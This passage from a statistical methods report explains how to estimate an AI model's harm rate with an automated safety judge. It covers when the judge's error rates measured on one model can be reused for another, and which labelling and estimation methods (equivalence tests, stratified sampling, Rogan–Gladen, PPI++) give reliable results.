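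An invented example with the same values of J shows how this happens. Suppose 30% of model A's replies and 25% of model B's are harmful. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 on model A and both 0.80 on model B. It flags 44% of A's replies and 35% of B's, so the raw gap is 9 points instead of the true 5. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 30% for A, which is right, and 0% for B. The gap grows to 30 points because the correction divides the raw gap by A's J of 0.3.

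The usual confidence interval does not account for this danger. If the models are assumed to share error rates, the estimated gap is the raw gap divided by J. Fiedler shows that the part of its variance due to calibration is therefore proportional to the square of the raw gap. When two models look nearly tied, that part almost vanishes, and the interval can be narrow even if the estimate is wrong.

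Fiedler proposes reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, all with intervals. A low J makes any corrected estimate unstable. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is a warning against sharing error rates, while one that includes zero is "necessary, but not sufficient" for sharing them. In the mathematics audit from the previous section, the interval for Mistral Large included zero, running from −0.25 to +0.02. The bias formula nevertheless predicts that borrowing Qwen's error rates would make the estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy 5.4 points too low. The actual error was 7.3 points, and Fiedler attributes the 1.9-point difference to sampling noise.

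For a safety judge, ΔJ has a more basic weakness. Since ΔJ is ΔSe plus ΔSp, the bias formula can also take the form

bias = (π·ΔJ − ΔSp) / J.

When harm is rare, π·ΔJ is tiny and nearly all of the bias comes from ΔSp. If a judge's sensitivity rises by three points and its specificity falls by three, ΔJ is zero but the corrected harm rate is 3.5 points too high. An evaluator should therefore look at the differences in sensitivity and specificity separately.

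### A good overall score can hide the difference

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a recent example of how little we can learn about a comparison from a pooled score. Six language models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. Some prompts pressured the model, for example with a firm claim that the film existed. An automatic scorer then decided whether each reply contained an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

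In a balanced audit of 288 replies, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, which most researchers would accept, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Crayton then checked the scorer's comparisons between prompts on 300 matched cases, each using the same model and question. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, though one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points.

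This evidence about safety judges is indirect. The study grouped replies by prompt rather than by model, and its reference raters were language models, so it measures disagreement between automatic systems. The lowest and highest false positive rates come from small groups (1 of 38 replies and 7 of 21), and a test for differences across all six prompts gave p = 0.105. But the same arithmetic applies to models, and the matched comparison showed a clear distortion.

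### The test, step by step

To decide whether the old error rates are good enough for a new model, an evaluator can proceed in this order:

1. Choose the largest bias in the harm rate that would be tolerable.
2. Turn it into a margin for sensitivity and a margin for specificity.
3. Draw random samples of the new model's flagged replies and of its unflagged replies.
4. Have people label both samples under the original written rule.
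5. Calculate an interval for each error rate and check whether it lies inside its margin.

The first step is to decide how much bias is tolerable, before anyone sees the new labels. Once the results are known, it is easy to choose a tolerance generous enough to accept them. The tolerance should depend on the decision at stake. If a developer expects a harm rate of about 2% and would delay a release at 3%, a bias of one percentage point could change the decision.

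For the second step, the evaluator has to allow for the two differences pushing the estimate the same way. The bias stays within a tolerance ε if

π·|ΔSe| + (1 − π)·|ΔSp| ≤ ε·J.

With a tolerance of one point and a J of 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.85 points. At a harm rate of 2%, margins of 0.7 points for specificity and 8 points for sensitivity just fit within that limit, so widening one means narrowing the other. With these margins, the judge's specificity on the new model has to be between 94.3% and 95.7%, and its sensitivity between 82% and 98%. The true harm rate is unknown at this stage, so the margins should fit for every plausible value. If it could be as high as 5% and the specificity margin stayed at 0.7 points, the sensitivity margin would have to shrink to just under 4 points.

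These margins surround 0.90 and 0.95, the values used in the correction. The bias depends on how far those values are from the new model's true values, regardless of the old model's, so it doesn't matter for this test how precisely the calibration set measured them.

A judge that has improved can also fail, because higher specificity biases the corrected rate too. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator, has two versions. One checks only that the model is not much worse than people, which suits choosing a judge. The other also fails a model that is too much better, which is the check needed when reusing a judge's error rates. Adding this second condition cut the pass rate of a better model from 98.4% to 3.0%.

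### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A more familiar test, for a significant difference between the judge's error rates on the two models, can't justify reusing the old rates. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

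In the worked example, specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, which nearly triples the estimated harm rate. If the evaluator measures specificity on 100 harmless replies from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a standard test would find no significant difference about six times in seven. The fewer replies people label, the more likely the old error rates are to pass the test. Crayton's p-value of 0.105 is weak evidence of no difference for the same reason. Crayton calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 harmless replies for each, and the audit had between 20 and 38.

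The mistake is common in work on judges. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human ones, finds p-values above 0.05, and concludes that the two are "statistically equivalent".

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other, unless the data rule out both possibilities. Tomek and colleagues describe the usual procedure, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Drug regulators have long used this rule, treating two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25.

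*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the method in a study of judges. The researchers altered answers in ways meant to leave their quality unchanged, and people rated 250 pairs on a five-point scale. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. That alone was weak evidence that quality was unchanged, so the researchers also tested the ratings against a preset margin of 0.30 points, and all eight comparisons passed.

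With a very large sample, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If an audit puts specificity on the new model between 94.4% and 94.8%, specificity has almost certainly changed from 95%, but the change is still within the margin of 0.7 points. An interval for ΔJ or for the change in an error rate that excludes zero is therefore not always a reason to reject reuse.

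### Sampling by verdict

Harmful replies are rare, so labelling a simple random sample is inefficient. A sample of 1,000 replies from the new model in the worked example would contain only about 20 harmful ones. The evaluator can instead sample separately from the replies the judge flagged and those it didn't, then weight each sample by the size of its group. Labelling some of the unflagged replies avoids the verification bias described in the previous section.

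Suppose the new model has written 10,000 replies. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.92, the replies divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 784 | 9,016 | 9,800 |
| Total | 964 | 9,036 | 10,000 |

The evaluator knows only the bottom row. People label 400 of the flagged replies and 600 of the unflagged ones. About 75 of the 400 flagged replies turn out to be harmful and 325 harmless. Scaling up to all 964 flags gives roughly 180 correct flags and 780 false alarms.

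This is nearly all the evaluator needs for specificity. About 9,000 of the unflagged replies must be harmless, whatever their labels show, so specificity is about 9,020 / (9,020 + 780), or 92%, with a 90% interval of about half a percentage point either side. The whole interval lies outside the margin of 94.3% to 95.7%, so the evaluator can confidently reject the old specificity. If the true specificity had been 95%, the same number of labels would probably have confirmed it. Measuring specificity this precisely from randomly chosen harmless replies would take more than 7,000 labels.

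Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it depends on the 20 harmful replies that the judge missed among 9,036. The 600 labels will include about one of them, and each one found represents about 15 missed replies in the whole batch.

| Misses found among 600 | Chance of finding that many | Estimated sensitivity | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.92 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
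| 2 | 24% | 0.86 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.94 |

The true sensitivity is 0.90 in every row, and the estimates differ only by chance. None of the intervals fits inside the margin of 0.82 to 0.98, so 600 labels are too few to show that the old sensitivity is good enough, whatever the estimate.

*SemReuse* (2026), a paper on reusing database search results, gives formulas for how many items must be labeled without finding a miss to guarantee a target sensitivity. With 180 correct flags, a sensitivity of at least 0.82 allows about 39 misses. If the batch had that many, a sample of about 680 unflagged replies would include at least one of them 95% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that sensitivity is at least 0.82. But if the batch had 20 misses, which is a sensitivity of 0.90, a sample of that size would contain none only about one time in five. To have a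 good chance of passing the two-sided test at that sensitivity, the evaluator would need to label roughly 3,200 unflagged replies.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had difficulty estimating sensitivity when they used language models to search records of AI agents at work for flaws in the benchmarks, such as broken tools or leaked answers. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records, and they weighted the results. When GPT-5.4 looked for broken tools, the 95% interval for its specificity was 0.88 to 0.90, but the interval for its sensitivity was 0.42 to 1.00. They calculated that a usable estimate of sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed flaws, and they struggled to find that many even with this sampling. If 2% of replies are harmful, someone sampling at random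 would have to read about 5,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

A judge that gives a probability instead of just a verdict can reduce the work of finding its errors. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. The validation sample drew heavily on reports with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, where most of the errors were, and included only 25 reports from below 0.30. Weighting then made the sample representative of all the reports.

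This works only if the judge is rarely confident and wrong. Suppose the judge gave 8,000 of the unflagged replies in the worked example very low probabilities of harm, and people labelled 25 of them. One harmful reply among the 25 would represent 320 harmful replies, more than the whole batch contains. Finding none would rule out only a harmful share above about 11%, or 900 replies. A new model that wraps harmful instructions in stories could produce such confident misses, so the evaluator should still label a good number of replies that the judge considers safe.

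Testing sensitivity thoroughly can therefore take more labelling than reusing the old error rates saves. Anyone who has labelled several thousand of the new model's replies can already estimate its harm rate well without the old rates. Fiedler acknowledges that the labels needed for diagnosis use up some of the savings, but points out that evaluators who have shown that the error rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models can benefit in later evaluations. They would need to check the rates again whenever the judge, its instructions or one of the models changed.

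### Errors in the human labels

The test also assumes that people label the replies correctly. When harm is rare, mistaken labels can make sensitivity look far too low, and sampling by verdict does not prevent this (see the section on clear-cut and borderline replies). Suppose people wrongly label 1% of harmless replies as harmful. Among the 600 unflagged replies, this adds about six false misses to the one real miss. Each of the seven stands for 15 replies, so the judge appears to have missed about 105 harmful replies instead of 20. Its estimated sensitivity falls to 0.63, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that its sensitivity had changed.

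Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of medical image readers (*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, 2025). When 10% of people were ill and 10% of the healthy people were wrongly labelled as ill, a perfect reader's measured sensitivity was about 53%.

A second person can remove most of the false misses by rereading only the few unflagged replies labelled "harmful". Finding harmful replies that readers overlooked takes more work, because it means rereading the rest of the sample.

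Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, explain that a judge's error rates measured against imperfect human labels describe its agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. An evaluator can correct for this if the annotators' own error rates are known and if, among replies with the same true label, their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The second condition is doubtful for safety labels because a harmful answer full of disclaimers may fool both a tired annotator and the judge, making the judge's sensitivity look better than it is.

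Readers who can see the verdict are especially likely to repeat the judge's mistakes. Mohl and colleagues let their human graders see the automated output, and they acknowledge that the human grades may contain undetected misses. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the researchers sampled replies by verdict but hid from the raters both the verdict and the method that produced each reply. A safety evaluator can combine this blinding with the shuffled batch from both models recommended earlier. If the readers now label the old calibration replies differently, the labelling rule has drifted, and any apparent change in the judge may reflect that drift.

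### Warning signs that need no new labels

Some checks take almost no effort and are worth running before anyone labels a reply. They can show that an old error rate is wrong for the new model, but a rate can pass them all and still be wrong.

One check uses only the flagged rate, because specificity is at least 1 minus that rate for any judge better than chance, as with the MLCommons figures in the first section. Hledík, Polechová and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, applied this reasoning to Slovakia's mass testing programme, which had no systematic follow-up tests to confirm the positives. In the county with the lowest rate, 100 of 34,307 tests were positive. Even if all 100 were false positives, the test's specificity was at least 99.6% after allowing for chance and for the choice of county, but the data gave no information about its sensitivity.

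In the worked example, a flagged rate of 9.64% shows only that specificity is at least about 0.90, which fits both the old value of 0.95 and the true value of 0.92. The bound is more informative on everyday requests, where almost every reply is harmless and nearly all flags are false alarms. If the judge flags 5% of the old model's replies to such requests and 8% of the new model's, its specificity has probably fallen. But everyday requests produce few refusals or partial answers on dangerous topics, so this check could miss a change in specificity on those replies.

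A second judge provides another check, because when two judges disagree about a reply, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses such disagreements to build an alarm that never goes off falsely, provided that each item has a correct answer. In a small demonstration with 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, the two judges' totals alone were enough to prove that they could not both be right at least half the time on every type of answer. The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when both make the same mistakes.

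The same logic gives a limit for safety judges. If two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, each is wrong on at most 10% of replies, whatever the harm rate, so they can disagree on at most about 20%. More disagreement would prove that at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong. But the limit is loose, and one judge's specificity could easily fall from 0.95 to 0.92 without pushing disagreement above it.

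Evaluators can also test the judge on artificial replies, as in the rewriting experiments on style. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates variants of existing items, each with an expected score, and counts how often the judge gives that score. If the judge often fails on variants that resemble the new model's style, evaluators have reason to doubt that the old error rates apply to that model.

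For sensitivity, the most useful free evidence may come from users who report harmful replies that the judge passed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows how to use confirmed reports to set an upper limit on a content moderation system's sensitivity. If 180 of a judge's flags are correct and confirmed reports identify 45 harmful replies that it missed, its sensitivity is at most 180 / 225, or 0.80. The count of correct flags has to be complete, or the limit will be too low. Reports can't show that sensitivity is high, because people who get harmful help they asked for have little reason to report it.

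## Estimating the harm rate when the old error rates do not hold

An evaluator who has shown that the old specificity is wrong for the new model, or who has no labels to test it, can still learn something about the harm rate from the flagged rate. How much they can learn depends on which of the new model's replies people can label, if any. In the previous section's example, the judge flagged 9.64% of the new model's 10,000 replies. The true harm rate, which the evaluator doesn't know, is 2%.

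### Bounds without any new labels

If nobody can label the new replies, the evaluator can replace each error rate with a range of plausible values and report every harm rate that fits. Suppose the judge's sensitivity on the new model is somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95, and its specificity is between 0.92 and 0.95. For a given flagged rate, a higher specificity means fewer false alarms, so more of the flags must be real. A lower sensitivity means that more harmful replies lie behind each correct flag. The lowest harm rate therefore combines the lowest specificity with the highest sensitivity:

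(0.0964 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.0164 / 0.87 = 1.9%.

The highest combines the opposite ends:

(0.0964 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0464 / 0.75 = 6.2%.

The four combinations show which range matters more.

| | Specificity 0.92 | Specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80 | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 1.9% | 5.2% |

Varying specificity across its 3-point range changes the estimated harm rate by 3.3 to 3.9 points, while varying sensitivity across its 15-point range changes it by at most 1 point. An evaluator can therefore tighten the bounds more by learning about specificity than about sensitivity.

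These bounds hold only if the flagged rate is exact. With 10,000 replies, the flagged rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Including that margin widens the bounds to 1.2% and 7.0%.

The bounds are reliable only if the assumed ranges contain the judge's true error rates on the new model. If the evaluator had assumed a specificity of at least 0.93, the lowest possible harm rate would have been 3.0%, above the true rate of 2%. The ranges can come from audits of the same judge on several similar models, or from tests on calibration replies rewritten in the new model's style. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on measurement error in medical records, recommends closely comparing the two populations on whatever is linked to the errors, and using sensitivity analysis (recalculating the result under different assumptions) when no suitable validation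 data exist. Realistic ranges can be too wide to be useful. Fiedler's audit found that one of a judge's error rates differed by 24 points between two models, and in this example even a specificity range that went down only to 0.90 would have brought the lower bound to zero.

Whether wide bounds are good enough depends on the decision. If the bounds on the harm rate are 1.9% and 6.2%, a developer who would delay a release at 3% cannot tell whether to delay, but one whose limit is 10% can go ahead.

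Some analysts prefer a probability distribution to bounds. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* describes the usual method, in which the analyst chooses a plausible distribution for each error rate, draws many pairs of values and corrects the data with each pair. If every value in the two ranges above is equally likely, 95% of the corrected harm rates fall between 2.1% and 5.7%. This interval is narrower than the bounds only because of the chosen distribution. The same calculation gives a 74% chance that the harm rate is above 3%, although the true rate is 2%.

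### Labelling only the flagged replies

A modest number of labels can remove specificity from the calculation altogether. The share of all replies that are both flagged and harmful is the flagged rate times the judge's precision on the new model. It is also sensitivity times the harm rate, so

π = p · precision / Se.

In the previous section's sample, 75 of the 400 labelled flagged replies were harmful, a precision of 18.75%. At that precision, correct flags make up 1.8% of all replies. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.95, the harm rate is between 1.9% and 2.3%, or between 1.5% and 2.7% after allowing for sampling error in the precision. This range is much narrower than the one without labels.

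The remaining assumption is that the judge's sensitivity is the same for the new model, and labeling flagged replies cannot test this. If the judge caught only 45% of the new model's harmful replies, the same number of correct flags would mean a harm rate of 4%.

### Correcting each kind of reply separately

Sometimes the evaluator knows why the error rates changed and can reuse the old labels without collecting new ones. This works if a recorded feature W, such as topic or style, explains the whole difference between the models, so that the judge's error rates for replies with the same value of W carry over.

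Let p(w) be the new model's flagged rate on one kind of reply, w, and π(w) the harm rate among its replies of that kind. The Rogan–Gladen correction for that kind alone is

π(w) = [p(w) + Sp(w) − 1] / [Se(w) + Sp(w) − 1].

The overall harm rate is the average of these, weighted by how common each kind is:

π = Σ_w Pr(w | B) · π(w).

The weights are each kind's share of all model B's replies, which a program can count. The evaluator uses the flagged rate within each kind to estimate how much harm that kind contains, without calculating an overall sensitivity. The formula for transporting overall sensitivity required the mix of kinds among harmful replies as an input, which is not known in advance. Here, that mix can be calculated from the estimates for each kind.

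In the earlier example of hedged replies, correcting with the old overall sensitivity gave a harm rate of 8.9% instead of the true 10%. The next table corrects the rate separately for each kind of reply, using a sensitivity of 0.75 for hedged replies and 0.95 for plain ones, and a specificity of 0.95 for both.

| | Hedged | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the new model's replies | 10.5% | 89.5% |
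| Flagged rate | 45% | 9.0% |
| Corrected harm rate | (0.45 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 57.1% | (0.090 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 4.5% |
| Contribution to the overall harm rate | 6 points | 4 points |

The contributions add up to the correct 10%. They also show that 60% of the harmful replies are hedged, a share that could not be counted directly.

Some evidence from depression screening supports this approach. *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors*, a study of mothers in home visiting programmes, reports earlier work in which a questionnaire had different error rates before and after birth. Estimating prevalence with separate sensitivities and specificities for the two periods left almost no bias, while ignoring the difference left considerable bias.

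The method fails if the judge's error rates within a kind have also changed. Suppose the new model also sets its hedged replies in fictional scenes, the evaluator has not recorded this, and the judge catches only 55% of the harmful ones. The flagged rate among hedged replies falls to 34%, and the method gives an overall harm rate of 8.3%. That is still closer to the true rate than the 7.5% from the old overall rates, but the evaluator could not tell from these numbers that it is wrong.

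When the judge does little better than chance on one kind of reply, a small error in the specificity used for that kind can cause a large error in its estimated harm rate. Suppose Youden's J is 0.10 on stories, which make up 10% of the new model's replies, and 10% of the stories are harmful. If the specificity used for stories is 2 points too high, the bias formula puts the harm rate among stories 18 points too high and the overall rate 1.8 points too high. The evaluator could label a sample of the stories and use the judge only for the other replies. If labelling isn't possible, the evaluator should let the harm rate among stories range from 0% to 100%, which adds 10 points to the width of the overall bounds.

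Narrow categories make it more plausible that error rates carry over within each one, but leave fewer calibration labels per category. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, a paper on correcting epidemiological tables, recommends combining groups with similar error rates. With few labels, however, two rates can look similar by chance, which is also why a non-significant difference between models is weak evidence that their error rates match.

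Severity is harder to use than topic or style. A program can recognise a numbered list, but deciding how dangerous a reply is takes nearly the same judgment as labelling it. A second AI system could sort replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, but its errors might also differ between the two models.

### What epidemiologists do with outside validation data

Epidemiologists distinguish internal validation data, which come from a sample of the people under study, from external data, which come from a separate study. Labels on model A's outputs are external data for an evaluation of model B. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* that relying on an external study can bias the analysis it was meant to correct.

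*Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart, 2019) covers trials of diet programmes in which participants often misreport how much salt they eat. A separate validation study estimates the error by comparing such reports with urine tests. If a characteristic affects the reporting error and differs between the two studies, applying the validation study's estimate to the trial introduces a bias equal to the product of that effect and that difference. The formula for the effect of stories on a judge's sensitivity has the same form.

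Ackerman and colleagues propose reweighting the validation study. A statistical model estimates how likely each person in the combined data is to belong to the trial, given characteristics such as age. People in the validation study who resemble the trial's participants then get more weight. Ackerman and colleagues tested this in 756 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 runs of each. As the two groups became less alike, the 95% intervals for the unweighted error estimate contained the true value less often, and eventually almost never. Weighting removed nearly all the bias when the model for the weights was correct, except in extreme cases, and usually still helped when the model was too simple. When the characteristics had no effect on the error, weighting made the intervals less reliable, because a few people received very large weights.

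An evaluator can't use this method unchanged. Ackerman and colleagues study a numerical error, the gap between reported and true intake, averaged over everyone. The equivalent for a judge is the average gap between verdict and true label, which depends on how many replies are harmful. Reweighting model A's replies to match model B's topics and styles would therefore work only if each kind of reply were harmful equally often in both models, or if the judge's two types of error happened to balance. Correcting each kind of reply separately avoids this extra assumption.

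Ross and colleagues offer two ways to account for features that affect errors in measuring a yes-or-no outcome: standardising by those features or modelling the outcome in successive steps. Standardising can bias an estimate of a causal effect, such as that of a mother's HIV infection on preterm birth, because adjusting for the feature can open a path through a collider, even though the adjustment is right for the error rates. Modelling in steps avoids this bias. The problem doesn't apply to a single harm rate, but it could matter to someone who uses a judge to measure whether a safety instruction reduces harm.

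*Flexibly Accounting for Exposure Misclassification With External Validation Data* (Edwards, Cole and Fox, 2020) uses a hypothetical study to show what can go wrong when researchers borrow predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity. The study follows 600 children with kidney disease, some of whose records are wrong about whether their kidney function was low. Children whose function was truly low reached kidney failure at 2.24 times the rate of the others. Ignoring the errors gave a ratio of 1.58. Borrowing sensitivity and specificity from 150 other children gave 2.19 (95% interval 1.17 to 4.11), close to the true ratio.

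When the outside data contained only true and recorded kidney function, borrowing the predictive values gave 1.30, which was worse than no correction. It gave 2.74 when the data also included outcomes and another risk factor. Low kidney function was equally common in both groups of children, so a difference in prevalence did not cause the poor result. The example concerns errors in a risk factor rather than an outcome, and both groups had essentially the same error rates in its invented data. It therefore supports borrowing sensitivity and specificity only where those rates carry over.

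### Three estimators that use the new model's own labels

Once people have labelled a sample of the new model's replies, the evaluator no longer needs to assume that the judge's error rates on the old model apply to the new one. Three common methods combine those labels with the judge's verdicts on the remaining replies.

One is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with sensitivity and specificity measured on the new labels. Another, the direct estimate, skips the error rates:

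π = p · Pr(Y = 1 | V = 1) + (1 − p) · Pr(Y = 1 | V = 0).

The direct estimate of the harm rate is the flagged share times precision, plus the unflagged share times the fraction of unflagged replies that are harmful. In the worked example, where 1 of the 600 labelled unflagged replies was harmful, it comes to 0.0964 × 0.1875 + 0.9036 × 0.0017, or 2.0%. An interval that allows for the small number of misses runs from about 1.6% to 2.8%.

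The same 1,000 labels are enough to estimate the harm rate, although they were far too few to confirm the old sensitivity. Each missed reply in the sample adds only 0.15 points to the harm rate but changes the estimated sensitivity by several points. An evaluator who only wants the new model's harm rate can therefore skip testing the old error rates. The direct estimate still needs accurate labels, because it rises by about one point if readers wrongly call 1% of harmless replies harmful.

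The third method is PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference. It requires a random sample of m labelled replies, and the judge also labels n others. With Ȳ for the harmful share in the labelled sample, and p̂ₘ and p̂ₙ for the judge's flagged rates on the labelled and unlabelled replies, the estimate is

π̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ₙ − p̂ₘ).

Suppose 2.4% of 1,000 labelled replies are harmful, and the judge flags 11% of them but only 9.5% of the other 9,000. The labelled sample probably contains more harm than usual by chance, so the estimate should come down a little. The tuning weight λ decides how much. Because both groups are random samples of the same model's replies, the bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. The value that minimises its variance is

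λ\* = [n / (n + m)] · π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)].

The second factor is the precision minus the harmful share of unflagged replies. This difference is about 0.18 here, so λ\* is about 0.17. The adjustment is 0.17 × (−1.5), so the estimate falls from 2.4% to about 2.1%. If the judge is no better than chance, J and λ\* are both 0, and the verdicts have no effect on the PPI++ estimate. In practice, the evaluator must estimate λ\* from the same data.

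The Rogan–Gladen correction belongs to the same family. In any labelled sample, p̂ₘ = Se·Ȳ + (1 − Sp)(1 − Ȳ) holds exactly if Se and Sp come from that sample, so Ȳ = (p̂ₘ + Sp − 1)/J. The correction applied to the unlabelled replies is therefore

(p̂ₙ + Sp − 1)/J = Ȳ + (p̂ₙ − p̂ₘ)/J,

which is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J. The next table compares the choices of λ for 1,000 random labels out of 10,000 replies in the worked example, using the usual large-sample formulas.

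| Method | λ | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±0.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.17 | ±0.8 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±1.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the new model's own rates | 1.22 | ±2.2 points |

When harm is this rare, adding the judge to human labels barely improves the estimate, and two of the methods make it much less precise. The judge is more useful for choosing which replies people read. Labelling 400 flagged and 600 unflagged replies and using the direct estimate gives a typical margin of ±0.5 percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to label nearly 3,000 randomly chosen replies to get the same margin.

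*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, with random labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is the most precise, followed by the original version and then the Rogan–Gladen correction, which has the larger variance unless the judge is perfect. The paper also derives an estimator that is as precise as PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. For these labels, the new estimator reduces to the direct estimate because its extra correction term is zero.

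The simulations used 2,000 items, 20 to 200 of them labelled. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original PPI. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. It was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels.

Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against three rivals on Chatbot Arena, with human votes for a tenth of the pairs. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and the direct estimate, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. Human votes alone on 41 to 49 pairs would give intervals roughly 0.25 wide, so even the best methods gained nothing from these judges. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from the Rogan–Gladen correction on this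 benchmark.

Splitting a fixed number of labels between two models can give a more accurate comparison than using them all on one. In Fiedler's mathematics questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, correcting the results for both models with 430 labels on Qwen's answers put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. Splitting the same number of labels between the two models and using PPI++ gave a gap of 0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that included the true gap of +0.3.

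### Why PPI++ does not rescue borrowed labels

Since PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator might hope to use it with the labels from model A. Fiedler proves that this leads back to the Rogan–Gladen correction. With labels from A and verdicts on B, the formula becomes

π̂_B = Ȳ_A + λ(p̂_B − p̂_A).

The bracket is no longer zero on average, because the two flagged rates belong to different models. If the judge has the same error rates on both, each flagged rate is p = Jπ + (1 − Sp), so p_B − p_A = J(π_B − π_A). The estimate is then right on average, whatever the two harm rates are, only if λ = 1/J. Substituting Ȳ_A = (p̂_A + Sp − 1)/J gives

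π̂_B = (p̂_A + Sp − 1)/J + (p̂_B − p̂_A)/J = (p̂_B + Sp − 1)/J,

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction with model A's error rates. The proof had to assume equal error rates to find λ, so changing the estimator hasn't removed that assumption.

In the worked example, model A has a harm rate of 8.2%, a flagged rate of 12% and a J of 0.85. The borrowed version gives 8.2% + (9.64% − 12%)/0.85, or 5.5%, the same wrong answer as before. An evaluator who kept the variance-minimising weight from A's labels, about 0.61, would get 6.8%, which is even further from the true 2%. Keeping that weight is equivalent to reusing model A's precision and its harmful share of unflagged replies.

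Using a judge's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. Landesberg and Narayan usually get more precise estimates by learning how scores relate to human labels than by correcting verdicts. But when they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data, their estimates were off by 0.14 in either direction at shares of 30% and 70%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which corrects yes-or-no verdicts, kept an average error below 0.007 because the judge's error rates had not changed.

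### Choosing a method and reporting it

| What the evaluator has | Method | What it assumes | Result when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | Bounds from ranges of Se and Sp | Both true values lie in their ranges | 1.9% to 6.2% |
| No new labels, but a recorded feature that explains the change | Correct each kind of reply, then average | Error rates carry over within each kind | Depends on the feature |
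| 400 labels on flagged replies | Flagged rate × precision / Se | Sensitivity lies in its range | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1,000 labels on flagged and unflagged replies | Direct estimate | Nothing about other models | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 labels on a random sample | Direct estimate or PPI++ | Nothing about other models | About ±0.8 points |

The 400 labels on flagged replies give about as narrow a range as the 1,000 labels in the next row, but only by assuming a value for the judge's sensitivity. The other 600 labels provide evidence of what the sensitivity is.

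Readers can check the choice only if the published results include the details behind it. Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judge-based results, and most of it applies to safety evaluations. Together with the points above, it suggests that a report should state:

- whose replies people labelled, including the model's version, the requests and how the evaluator chose the replies;
- when people labelled them, and which version of the judge and its instructions produced the verdicts;
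- the written rule that the readers followed, and how often they disagreed;
- the raw flagged rate, the method of correction, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, separately for each model where possible;
- which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers;
- which quantities the evaluator assumed to be the same for both models, and the evidence for that.

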